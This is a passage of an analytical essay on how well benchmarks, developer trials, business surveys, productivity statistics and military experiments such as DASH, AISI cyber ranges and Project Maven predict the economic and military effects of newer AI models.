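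A rising benchmark score may therefore barely improve the quality of assisted work until people change how they use the model. The translators' grades did rise with compute, so this doesn't hold for every task. Merali also extends the 8% trend into a forecast for US productivity, but results from half-hour tasks can't be used to predict how many firms will adopt the models or how those firms will reorganise around them.

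### METR's trials with software developers

Merali's participants worked on tasks set for a study, whereas *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) timed people on their own work. METR recruited 16 developers of large open-source programs, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks, typically about two hours long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. Because the developers had defined the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or splitting one job into several couldn't make AI seem more productive, as it can in studies that count lines of code.

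The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The slowdown is specific to its setting, because the developers knew their code extremely well, the projects had strict standards, and the main models were Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date. The experienced developers' misjudgement of their own speed is more useful to a forecaster today. They were wrong by nearly 40 percentage points, so surveys that ask workers how much AI helps them are weak evidence, as is the informal twelvefold estimate from Anthropic's staff.

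METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who by then were increasingly using coding agents. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

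Both later intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish a speed-up. METR still thinks there was one, probably larger than these figures. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the effect of newer models as "material acceleration", while the February update calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the speed-up.

The main reason is selection. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

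For example, a developer might have ten two-hour tasks. AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 70% on the other two, an overall saving of 22%. If the developer keeps those two out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

TFD (2026) found some support for this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI saved an estimated 6% of time across all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. Developers can apparently tell, at least roughly, where AI will help, so it would probably have saved a lot of time on the tasks they withheld.

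The time spent on each task has also become harder to record, because some developers run an agent on one task and work on another while they wait. Others never finished some of the tasks they had been assigned by coin flip to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same set tasks, which would be easier to compare but less like real work. The underlying problem will get worse as models improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

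Analysts are therefore turning to measures of output. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate assumes that a line of the new code is worth as much as a line of the old, and the first trial avoided this kind of assumption.

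### Two tests of finished work

Another approach is to let the model do a whole job and have people judge the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used tasks that professionals had written from their own experience, such as preparing a price quotation for a client. Experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly used projects that freelancers had already completed, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version.

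The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the latest Remote Labor Index results. Import AI (2026) dates them to July 2026 and gives a slightly higher top score of 16.1%. OpenAI published GPT-5.5's GDPval score when it launched the model.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations (220 in the public set used for scoring) | 240 projects |
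| Usual product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What counts as success | Experts rate the work better than the professional's, or as good | Evaluators find it at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a client |
| Best score in the first tests (2025) | 47.6%, Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.5%, the agent Manus |
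| Latest top score | 84.9%, GPT-5.5 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

In the last row, the same model matches professionals on most of GDPval but almost none of the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compare the model with a paid human, so their scoring rules differ less than their results. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point to the kind of product each test requires. GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index leans heavily towards multimedia, which models find harder to make and to inspect. In the Remote Labor Index's first tests, evaluators judged 46% of the models' submissions to be of poor quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. More recently, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but submitted it with a malformed 3D model that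 looked nothing like the picture.

GDPval's instructions also make its tasks easier. They tell the model where to find data and what the result should look like, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length. The Remote Labor Index also supplies a brief and the necessary files, so the instructions can't explain the whole gap. But a GDPval score may overstate how well a model would do in an office where nobody writes such instructions.

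The greater length of the freelance projects doesn't seem to be the explanation, because within the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. METR's method of forecasting from task length therefore doesn't work for this mixture of jobs.

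Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, the first tests gave models an hour and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. The newer model clearly helped too, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% under similar conditions to Fable 5. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

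A forecaster who ignored this and extended the rise for another nine months would get 29% for April 2027 with a straight line, or 58% using log odds. Two points from different set-ups aren't enough to choose between these forecasts. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) has much more data, with over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks. It found that abilities improved gradually and across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. That makes trends a better guide for text-based work, but the study did not include the multimedia projects that dominate the Remote Labor Index.

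Comparing the newest models with people has also become harder. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra leave out GDPval, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models only against one another. Automated judges cannot yet replace human ones. The Center for AI Safety adjusted one to match human verdicts on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, almost three times the score from human judges. It still put the models in roughly the right order.

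Neither score measures the share of jobs that a model can take over. GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on private software, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that need a conversation with the client. A month-end close mainly produces spreadsheets, so its output is more like GDPval's than the Remote Labor Index's, but the bookkeeper also needs unwritten knowledge about the firm.

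### What checking costs

Someone has to find out whether the model's work is good enough, and that takes time even when it is. If a failed attempt has to be redone by hand, then on average:

time saved = T − R − (1 − p) × F

T is the time the task takes without a model, R is the time to check the model's work, p is the model's success rate and F is the time to redo a failed task. The formula leaves out the time spent writing instructions and assumes that the checker catches every failure.

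Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time, checking its work takes 10 minutes, and redoing a failed task takes a person as long as doing it without the model. On a one-hour task, the person spends 10 minutes checking and an average of 12 minutes redoing failures, which saves 38 minutes. On a 15-minute task, the person spends 10 minutes checking and an average of 3 minutes redoing failures, which saves only 2 minutes.

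| | One-hour task | 15-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Saved at 80% success | 38 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Saved at 95% success | 47 minutes | 4 minutes 15 seconds |
| Gain from the better model | 9 minutes | 2 minutes 15 seconds |

For the short task, halving the checking time would save another 5 minutes, more than twice what the better model adds. If redoing a task takes as long as doing it without the model, the model saves time only when its success rate is higher than R/T, the checking time divided by the task time. This threshold is 17% for the one-hour task and 67% for the short one. A model can therefore save more time on long tasks that it often fails than on short ones that it usually gets right.

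Patwardhan and colleagues made the same calculation for GDPval. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But experts took 109 minutes to assess a submission and preferred GPT-5's work only 39% of the time. Including the time for a professional to check the work and redo the failures, using GPT-5 was 1.12 times as fast as working without a model.

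If a tie is good enough, the same formula gives a factor of about 2.3 for GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%. Even a model that never failed would reach only 3.6 if someone still spent 109 minutes checking each piece of work. The graders were new to each piece, so a regular user might well be faster. But the calculation leaves out the damage from serious mistakes, and experts judged that about 3% of GPT-5's losing submissions would have been catastrophic if used.

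Checking can also take longer as people hand more work to models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code submission all grew several times faster than those gains. The data come from ordinary use rather than an experiment, so AI may not be the only cause. Still, a forecast that multiplies one developer's speed-up by the number of developers will leave out the time that code waits for review.

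A firm could save more time by not checking results if missed errors are quick to fix. On the one-hour task, checking and redoing take an average of 13 minutes at 95% success. Without checks, one result in 20 is wrong and nobody notices at first, so skipping them saves time only if a missed error takes less than 260 minutes on average to put right (13 divided by 0.05). A mislabelled expense might take less than that, but releasing restricted funds by mistake could take far more.

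If a month-end close consisted of sixteen one-hour tasks, a model that succeeded on 80% of them would cut the bookkeeper's work from 16 hours to just under 6, and one that succeeded on 95% would cut it to about 3.5. The firm would have good reason to buy either model, but the forecast that the model would complete the close unsupervised would still be wrong.

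## Business surveys and economic statistics

A firm that cuts its month-end close from 16 hours to six saves ten hours but doesn't yet produce more. Output rises only if the bookkeeper spends those hours on other useful work, or if the firm pays for fewer hours and the bookkeeper works the rest for someone else. To forecast AI's effect on a whole economy, economists therefore need to know how many tasks AI makes cheaper, by how much, and what workers do with the freed time.

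### The cost-share rule

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known cautious forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), using a short rule:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's costs affected × average saving on those costs

If tasks that account for 10% of costs become 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output at 2% lower cost. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

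Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the economy's tasks. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, borrowing the 23% figure from a study of computer vision. Two experiments with early chatbots suggested labour savings of about 27%, or 14.4% once he included other costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade.

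Those inputs describe the models of 2023. The other rows below use invented inputs to show what a stronger model would have to change:

| Share of costs affected | Average saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% |
| 4.6% | 30% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |

A model that only does the same tasks better can't add much, since the gain would be 4.6% even if it did them for free. A large effect requires a model that firms can use on many more tasks, which depends on reliability and price as well as ability.

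The formula is less controversial than its inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made in the same year using the same formula. Their median estimate was about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly the total Acemoglu expected over ten years.

The rule also accounts only for a one-time rise in the level of productivity, whereas AI that speeds up research could raise growth year after year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* calls this the most important channel and objects that Acemoglu dismissed it in a sentence. The objection is stronger now that models have begun to prove major theorems, but theorems don't affect output until they are turned into products.

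### Bottlenecks

A similar calculation shows how much faster a whole process becomes when AI speeds up one part of it:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If AI makes 30% of a process ten times faster, the remaining 70% takes as long as before and the 30% shrinks to 3%. The process now takes 73% of the original time, so it is only 1.37 times as fast.

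| Share of the process affected | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

Speeding up the steps that AI affects by 100 times instead of 10 makes little difference to the whole process if those steps are 30% of it, but a large difference if they are 90%. A forecaster who sees several strong models in a row have little economic effect can't assume the same of the next one, because it might extend AI to most of the remaining steps.

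The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another. If two steps run at the same time and AI speeds up only the shorter one, the whole process takes just as long. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of the research up to March 2026, identifies code reviews and meetings as bottlenecks for programmers who use AI.

### Three views of what comes next

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be slow even if models improve quickly. They divide the path from a model to its effects into four stages: developers improve the methods, companies build products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model directly shortens only the first. In slides on the essay, Narayanan matches the stages to different kinds of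 evidence, from benchmarks to economic indicators.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that releasing a product to millions of people doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. They also argue that AI tends to speed up work that earlier software had already made efficient, while the real bottlenecks, such as regulation, remain. But they describe their thesis as almost tautological and decline to say what the world will look like in 2035, which makes the thesis hard to score. They are more specific in a 2026 essay that Willison quotes, where they reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it passes some threshold of ability, using software engineers as the test case.

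The second view is that some of the gains exist but the statistics miss them. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) notes that firms adopting a major technology also have to redesign their work and retrain their staff, and national accounts record little of this as investment. Suppose a firm takes 5 of its 100 employees off production for a year to rebuild its processes. Measured output per worker falls by about 5%, although the firm has built something valuable. When the five return to production and output rises, the statistics credit the whole rise to that later year. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards. After adjusting for unrecorded investment linked to computers and software, the paper estimates that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

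The history of computing makes this plausible for AI, but people could also use it to excuse any disappointing figure. Weak productivity could mean that firms are investing heavily in reorganisation or that AI isn't helping them. Distinguishing between the two requires directly measuring what firms spend on reorganising.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the world economy and leads to the most dramatic forecasts. It describes a loop in which investment buys compute, compute lets AI do more tasks, AI "digital workers" raise output, and part of that output pays for more compute. The crucial difference from the cost-share rule is that the supply of digital workers keeps growing, while the supply of people hardly does.

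Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. With GATE's default setting, and if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, unlimited AI labour on 30% of tasks would multiply labour's total contribution by about 2.5, compared with 1.43 in the bottleneck table. The figure is higher because GATE lets plentiful work of one kind partly make up for scarce work of another. When Potlogea and Ho added cautious investors, workers who can't change tasks and developers who capture little of the value of their research, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

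GATE's developers themselves consider its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. GATE's recommended AI investment for 2025 was also $25 trillion, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, puts actual AI-related capital spending in 2026 at just over $1 trillion. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity or the model leaves out something they can see. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, lists several possible omissions, including regulation and the slower progress of AI in physical work. The model also leaves out research outside AI hardware and software, which could make growth even faster than it forecasts.

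The three views overlap, since all of them allow for weak figures in the early years. They differ in these predictions:

| View | What it alone predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Output and employment stay near their trends for years after a large jump in ability | A sharp break in either within a year or two of such a jump |
| J-curve | Firms that reorganise look unproductive at first, then improve faster in the statistics than in reality | No later gain at firms that reorganised early |
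| GATE | Growth of 12% or more a year once AI can do about 40% of tasks | Ordinary growth when AI can do that much |

Nobody has measured what share of the economy's tasks AI can now do, so ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't yet refute GATE's main prediction. If the share is already above 40%, ordinary growth is strong evidence against GATE, because the model counts the tasks AI can do and includes no delay for firms to adopt AI.

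### Adoption and profits

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI in any business function. According to Lichtenberg, 25.0% now do, and another 28.2% expect to within six months. For *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Gallup (2026) asked employees instead. For *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (2026) asked companies about profits.

| Measure, second half of 2026 | Share |
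|---|---|
| US business establishments that use AI (Census Bureau) | 25% |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53% |
| US employees who use it daily (Gallup) | 16% |
| Companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit (McKinsey) | 37% |

The share of companies reporting an effect on profit in McKinsey's survey is higher than the share using AI at all in the Census Bureau's, which is possible only because the two surveyed different populations. Even within one survey, the result depends on whether one counts firms or the workers they employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI around the turn of the year, but that these firms employed 32% of workers. Forecasters also can't compare the latest Census figure with those from before November 2025, when the bureau broadened its question.

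Most adopters still make limited use of AI. In the data from Bonney and colleagues, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer. Adoption is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, but McKinsey's 37% figure has not risen. These results are consistent with either slow diffusion or the early part of a J-curve. They give little support to a forecast that better models will raise profits within a year.

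Managers' own estimates need caution too. The March review describes a survey of almost 750 financial executives, in which executives perceived much larger productivity gains than their revenue implied. The gains implied by revenue for 2025 were about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives may have noticed real savings before they showed up in sales, or they may have misjudged the savings, as METR's programmers did.

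### Layoffs and employment

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. It also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. Lichtenberg explains that subtracting one figure from the other would be a mistake. The layoff count includes only announced cuts that a company attributed to AI, so it misses firms that quietly stop hiring. The construction figure depends on an estimated trend, and those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

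The layoff announcements are also a poor guide to what models can do. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October, a drop of 97%, even though models became much stronger over those five months. The announcements probably depend more on business conditions and on which explanation sounds best to investors.

Employment records avoid that problem, but they give mixed results. The March review describes a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet average earnings and hours hardly changed, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. This is good evidence that saved time doesn't automatically become higher pay or fewer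 jobs. But the study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's launch, before firms had capable agents.

Young workers may be an exception. An August 2026 Stanford study, reported in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026), found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations about 19% below a comparison level. The Danish study found no such effect on early-career workers at firms that encouraged chatbot use. Stronger models could explain the difference in the newer data, but so could differences between the two countries' labour markets or a weak market for technology jobs.

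A calm labour market doesn't rule out later job losses. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg reports that Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, job losses made possible by the models of 2026 could come in a recession years later, and people might blame whichever model is new then.

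### Productivity figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in its December 2026 *Productivity and Costs* release that US productivity, measured as output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020. It grew 2.4% over the whole year. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947.

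Productivity growth has accelerated, but AI is only one possible cause, and the first three years of faster growth came before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small and that the acceleration probably has older causes. The staff did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter.

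Economists disagreed about this earlier in the year. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said that AI is "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026), while Brynjolfsson wrote that the take-off was finally visible. By March, according to the review, the economist Jason Furman had come to agree with Brynjolfsson, but only that there was a modest effect. In November, Furman (2026) still called the signs of higher productivity debatable and not large in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*.

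Furman's main calculation concerns demand rather than productivity. Building data centres creates demand for goods and workers whether or not the AI inside them is useful. In a simulation with the Federal Reserve's economic model, this construction had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the rise in share prices brought the effect to 0.6%. Forecasters can easily mistake this growth for evidence that AI makes workers more productive, and so count spending on the technology as a benefit of using it.

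The best hint of a productivity effect comes from a single sector, information. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) finds that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI appeared, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect an effect to show up there first, since more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. But Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, so some of the sector's growth may come from selling AI rather than using it.

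### Why one model is hard to see

The figures can already rule out very large effects. If AI had raised output per worker by 10% across the economy in the past year, annual growth of 2.4% would be almost impossible to explain. The effects that one new model might plausibly have are much harder to detect.

Suppose the firms that use AI account for 40% of the economy's costs and apply it to a tenth of those costs, or 4% of the total. A new model that raised the average saving from 20% to 30% would be a great success for its developer, but by the cost-share rule it would add only 0.4% to productivity, or 0.2 points a year if firms took two years to switch. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of annual growth that was 0.3 points lower than the December figure, so a routine revision was larger than the model's annual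 effect.

Later revisions can take years. The December release, for example, included new benchmark data on manufacturing output for 2022 and 2023. By the time a quarter's figures have settled, developers will have replaced the models people were using that quarter several times. Firms also adopt new models while they are still learning to use old ones, so a rise in the 2027 figures could come from a model released that year or from staff who had learned to use one from 2025.

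Data on individual firms could give better evidence of a new model's effects if they recorded which model each firm used and when it switched. Researchers could then compare firms that switched early with similar firms that switched late. The Census adoption figure records only whether a business uses AI, so it can show that use is spreading. Bonney and colleagues' more detailed questions can show whether firms are using AI for more of their work, but neither source identifies the model responsible.

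Even the adoption figures would be of little use in assessing the forecast about the month-end close. Lichtenberg reports that growth in AI use has slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees, which is a reason to doubt that small firms will quickly let AI do their bookkeeping. But the figures count a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements as an adopter, the same as one whose accounts a model runs unsupervised. If the forecast came true at a few thousand small firms that already used AI for something else, the Census figure wouldn't change.

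## Military tests and wartime use

Armed forces choose what to publish, unlike statistical agencies, which release employment and productivity figures on a schedule. The public evidence that better models bring a military advantage therefore comes from a few experiments, a series of exercises and one war. A forecast of military advantage is also harder to fulfil than an economic forecast, because an opponent is trying to prevent that advantage.

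### Models or organisations

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the strongest version of the claim in *Situational Awareness*, which also forecast AI systems able to do AI research by 2027. He argues that these systems would soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. A lead of one to three years could then be decisive. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with newer technology destroyed much of Iraq's army while suffering very few losses.

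The political scientist Stephen Biddle had already disputed that reading of the war in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). US Marines with older tanks also suffered very few losses, and Iraqi units made basic mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly. In simulations of one battle, correcting the Iraqi mistakes greatly increased American losses, even though the American equipment stayed the same. Biddle concluded that new technology is devastating mainly against an opponent who makes such mistakes.

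Two other scholars stress adoption. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that armed forces benefit from an invention only if they can pay for it and reorganise around it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies made better use of it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that the countries whose economies gained most from technologies such as electricity were those that trained enough engineers to spread them, which were not always the leading inventors.

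An experiment could test these views by giving both an older and a newer model to units that had practised with such tools and units that hadn't, then having each unit face an opponent that could react freely. If Aschenbrenner's view applied to current models, unpractised units with the newer model should do better than practised units with the older one. If organisation matters more, the practised units should usually do better. Nobody has published such an experiment. Even a clear result would apply only to current models, so Aschenbrenner could still be right about superintelligence.

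### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Both produce courses of action, which are short plans for a task such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft. The figures below for the first two rounds come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), and those for the third come from an official article by Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

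| Round (2025) | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Seven times as fast, with no more mistakes |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all workable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans workable | Under a minute; 97% workable for the best tool |

The 400-fold speed-up in headlines about DASH 2 is the ratio of plans per minute. A commander waiting for a set of options cares more about the delay, which fell by a factor of 120.

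The Department of War reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", but Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, told reporters that those plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In one example from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, a tool proposed infrared-guided weapons without properly accounting for the weather. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people working under pressure also produce many unworkable plans.

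Subtle errors like that one are the hardest for a reviewer to catch. Suppose an officer checks every plan, accepts all the workable ones and misses one faulty plan in five. The department puts one tool's share of workable plans at 70% before a proposed fix. At that rate, about 8% of the plans the officer accepts will be faulty. If 97% are workable, only 0.6% of the accepted plans will be faulty. Once a tool takes only seconds, a higher share of workable plans therefore matters far more than extra speed.

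DASH 3 appeared to solve this problem, but the comparison favoured the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, described them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. The participants had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and often forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all of that material so its software could read it.

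The 97% figure is also for the best of seven teams' tools, and the Air Force could identify that tool only afterwards. One participant described some of the AI plans as "about 80% solutions". The simulation didn't fully include weather, which had caused problems for a tool in the previous round. Organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand.

Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, making one instant would speed up the whole process by only about 8%. Bottlenecks limit gains in firms in the same way.

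DASH is good evidence that software can speed up one step of planning, but it can't show what a stronger model would add, because the Air Force hasn't named the companies and its published results don't compare successive versions of a language model. A later round, which Edwards (2026) describes in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, was partly a test of how people were organised. A member of the Space Force led a crew that worked alongside Air Force battle managers, and software developers on the same floor changed the tools in response to feedback.

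### Cyber ability across model generations

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares successive models. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, and by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* they completed half. AISI also measures time horizons as METR does, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The next two leading models exceeded even that trend, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

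Those two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, also reached the limits of the test. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so the institute could no longer tell how long a task would have to be before they failed.

It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to take over from start to finish without help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for its hardest range:

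| Range | Difficulty | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended; about 20 hours for an expert | Mythos Preview 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Unsolved before Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, no deliberately planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol none; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra every completed run |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

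This is the best public evidence that the model itself matters, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range that its successors solved. The improvement did not require units to retrain or commanders to change procedures. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

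Cyber ranges still don't test models against active defenders. No security team was monitoring Zero Energy, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI also turned off the public version's safeguards. In its earlier ranges, the attacker started with access already gained and faced no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says its results don't show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

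Tests on real software and hardware show a smaller jump between the same generations. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any "elite" challenges. The tasks differ from AISI's, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, but a forecaster who had seen only the Zero Energy results would probably expect too much.

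How long a lead lasts also matters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the leading models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. An armed force has to use that advantage within months, before others reach the same level, and defenders can use the stronger models too. The gap could widen again if open models don't match the jump that began with Mythos Preview, and AISI doesn't know whether they will.

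### Maven in exercises

The best-documented military system took much longer than that to develop. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the software company Palantir now builds the project's main product, the Maven Smart System. The system puts drone video, satellite images, other intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on one map, marks possible targets and suggests weapons for striking them.

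*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), written for a Georgetown University research centre, studies the development of Maven. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ran from computer simulations up to live fire at practice targets. The corps's targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

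A hundredfold reduction in staff is impressive, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and satellites and networks improved over the 20 years between them. Probasco doesn't define the performance that the corps matched, and leaves out technical details because the system is in use.

Much of the saving may also have little to do with how capable the AI is. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If those figures are taken literally, software that made the gathering instant would let analysts work 33 times as fast without improving their analysis. Faster recognition could even be less accurate. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms.

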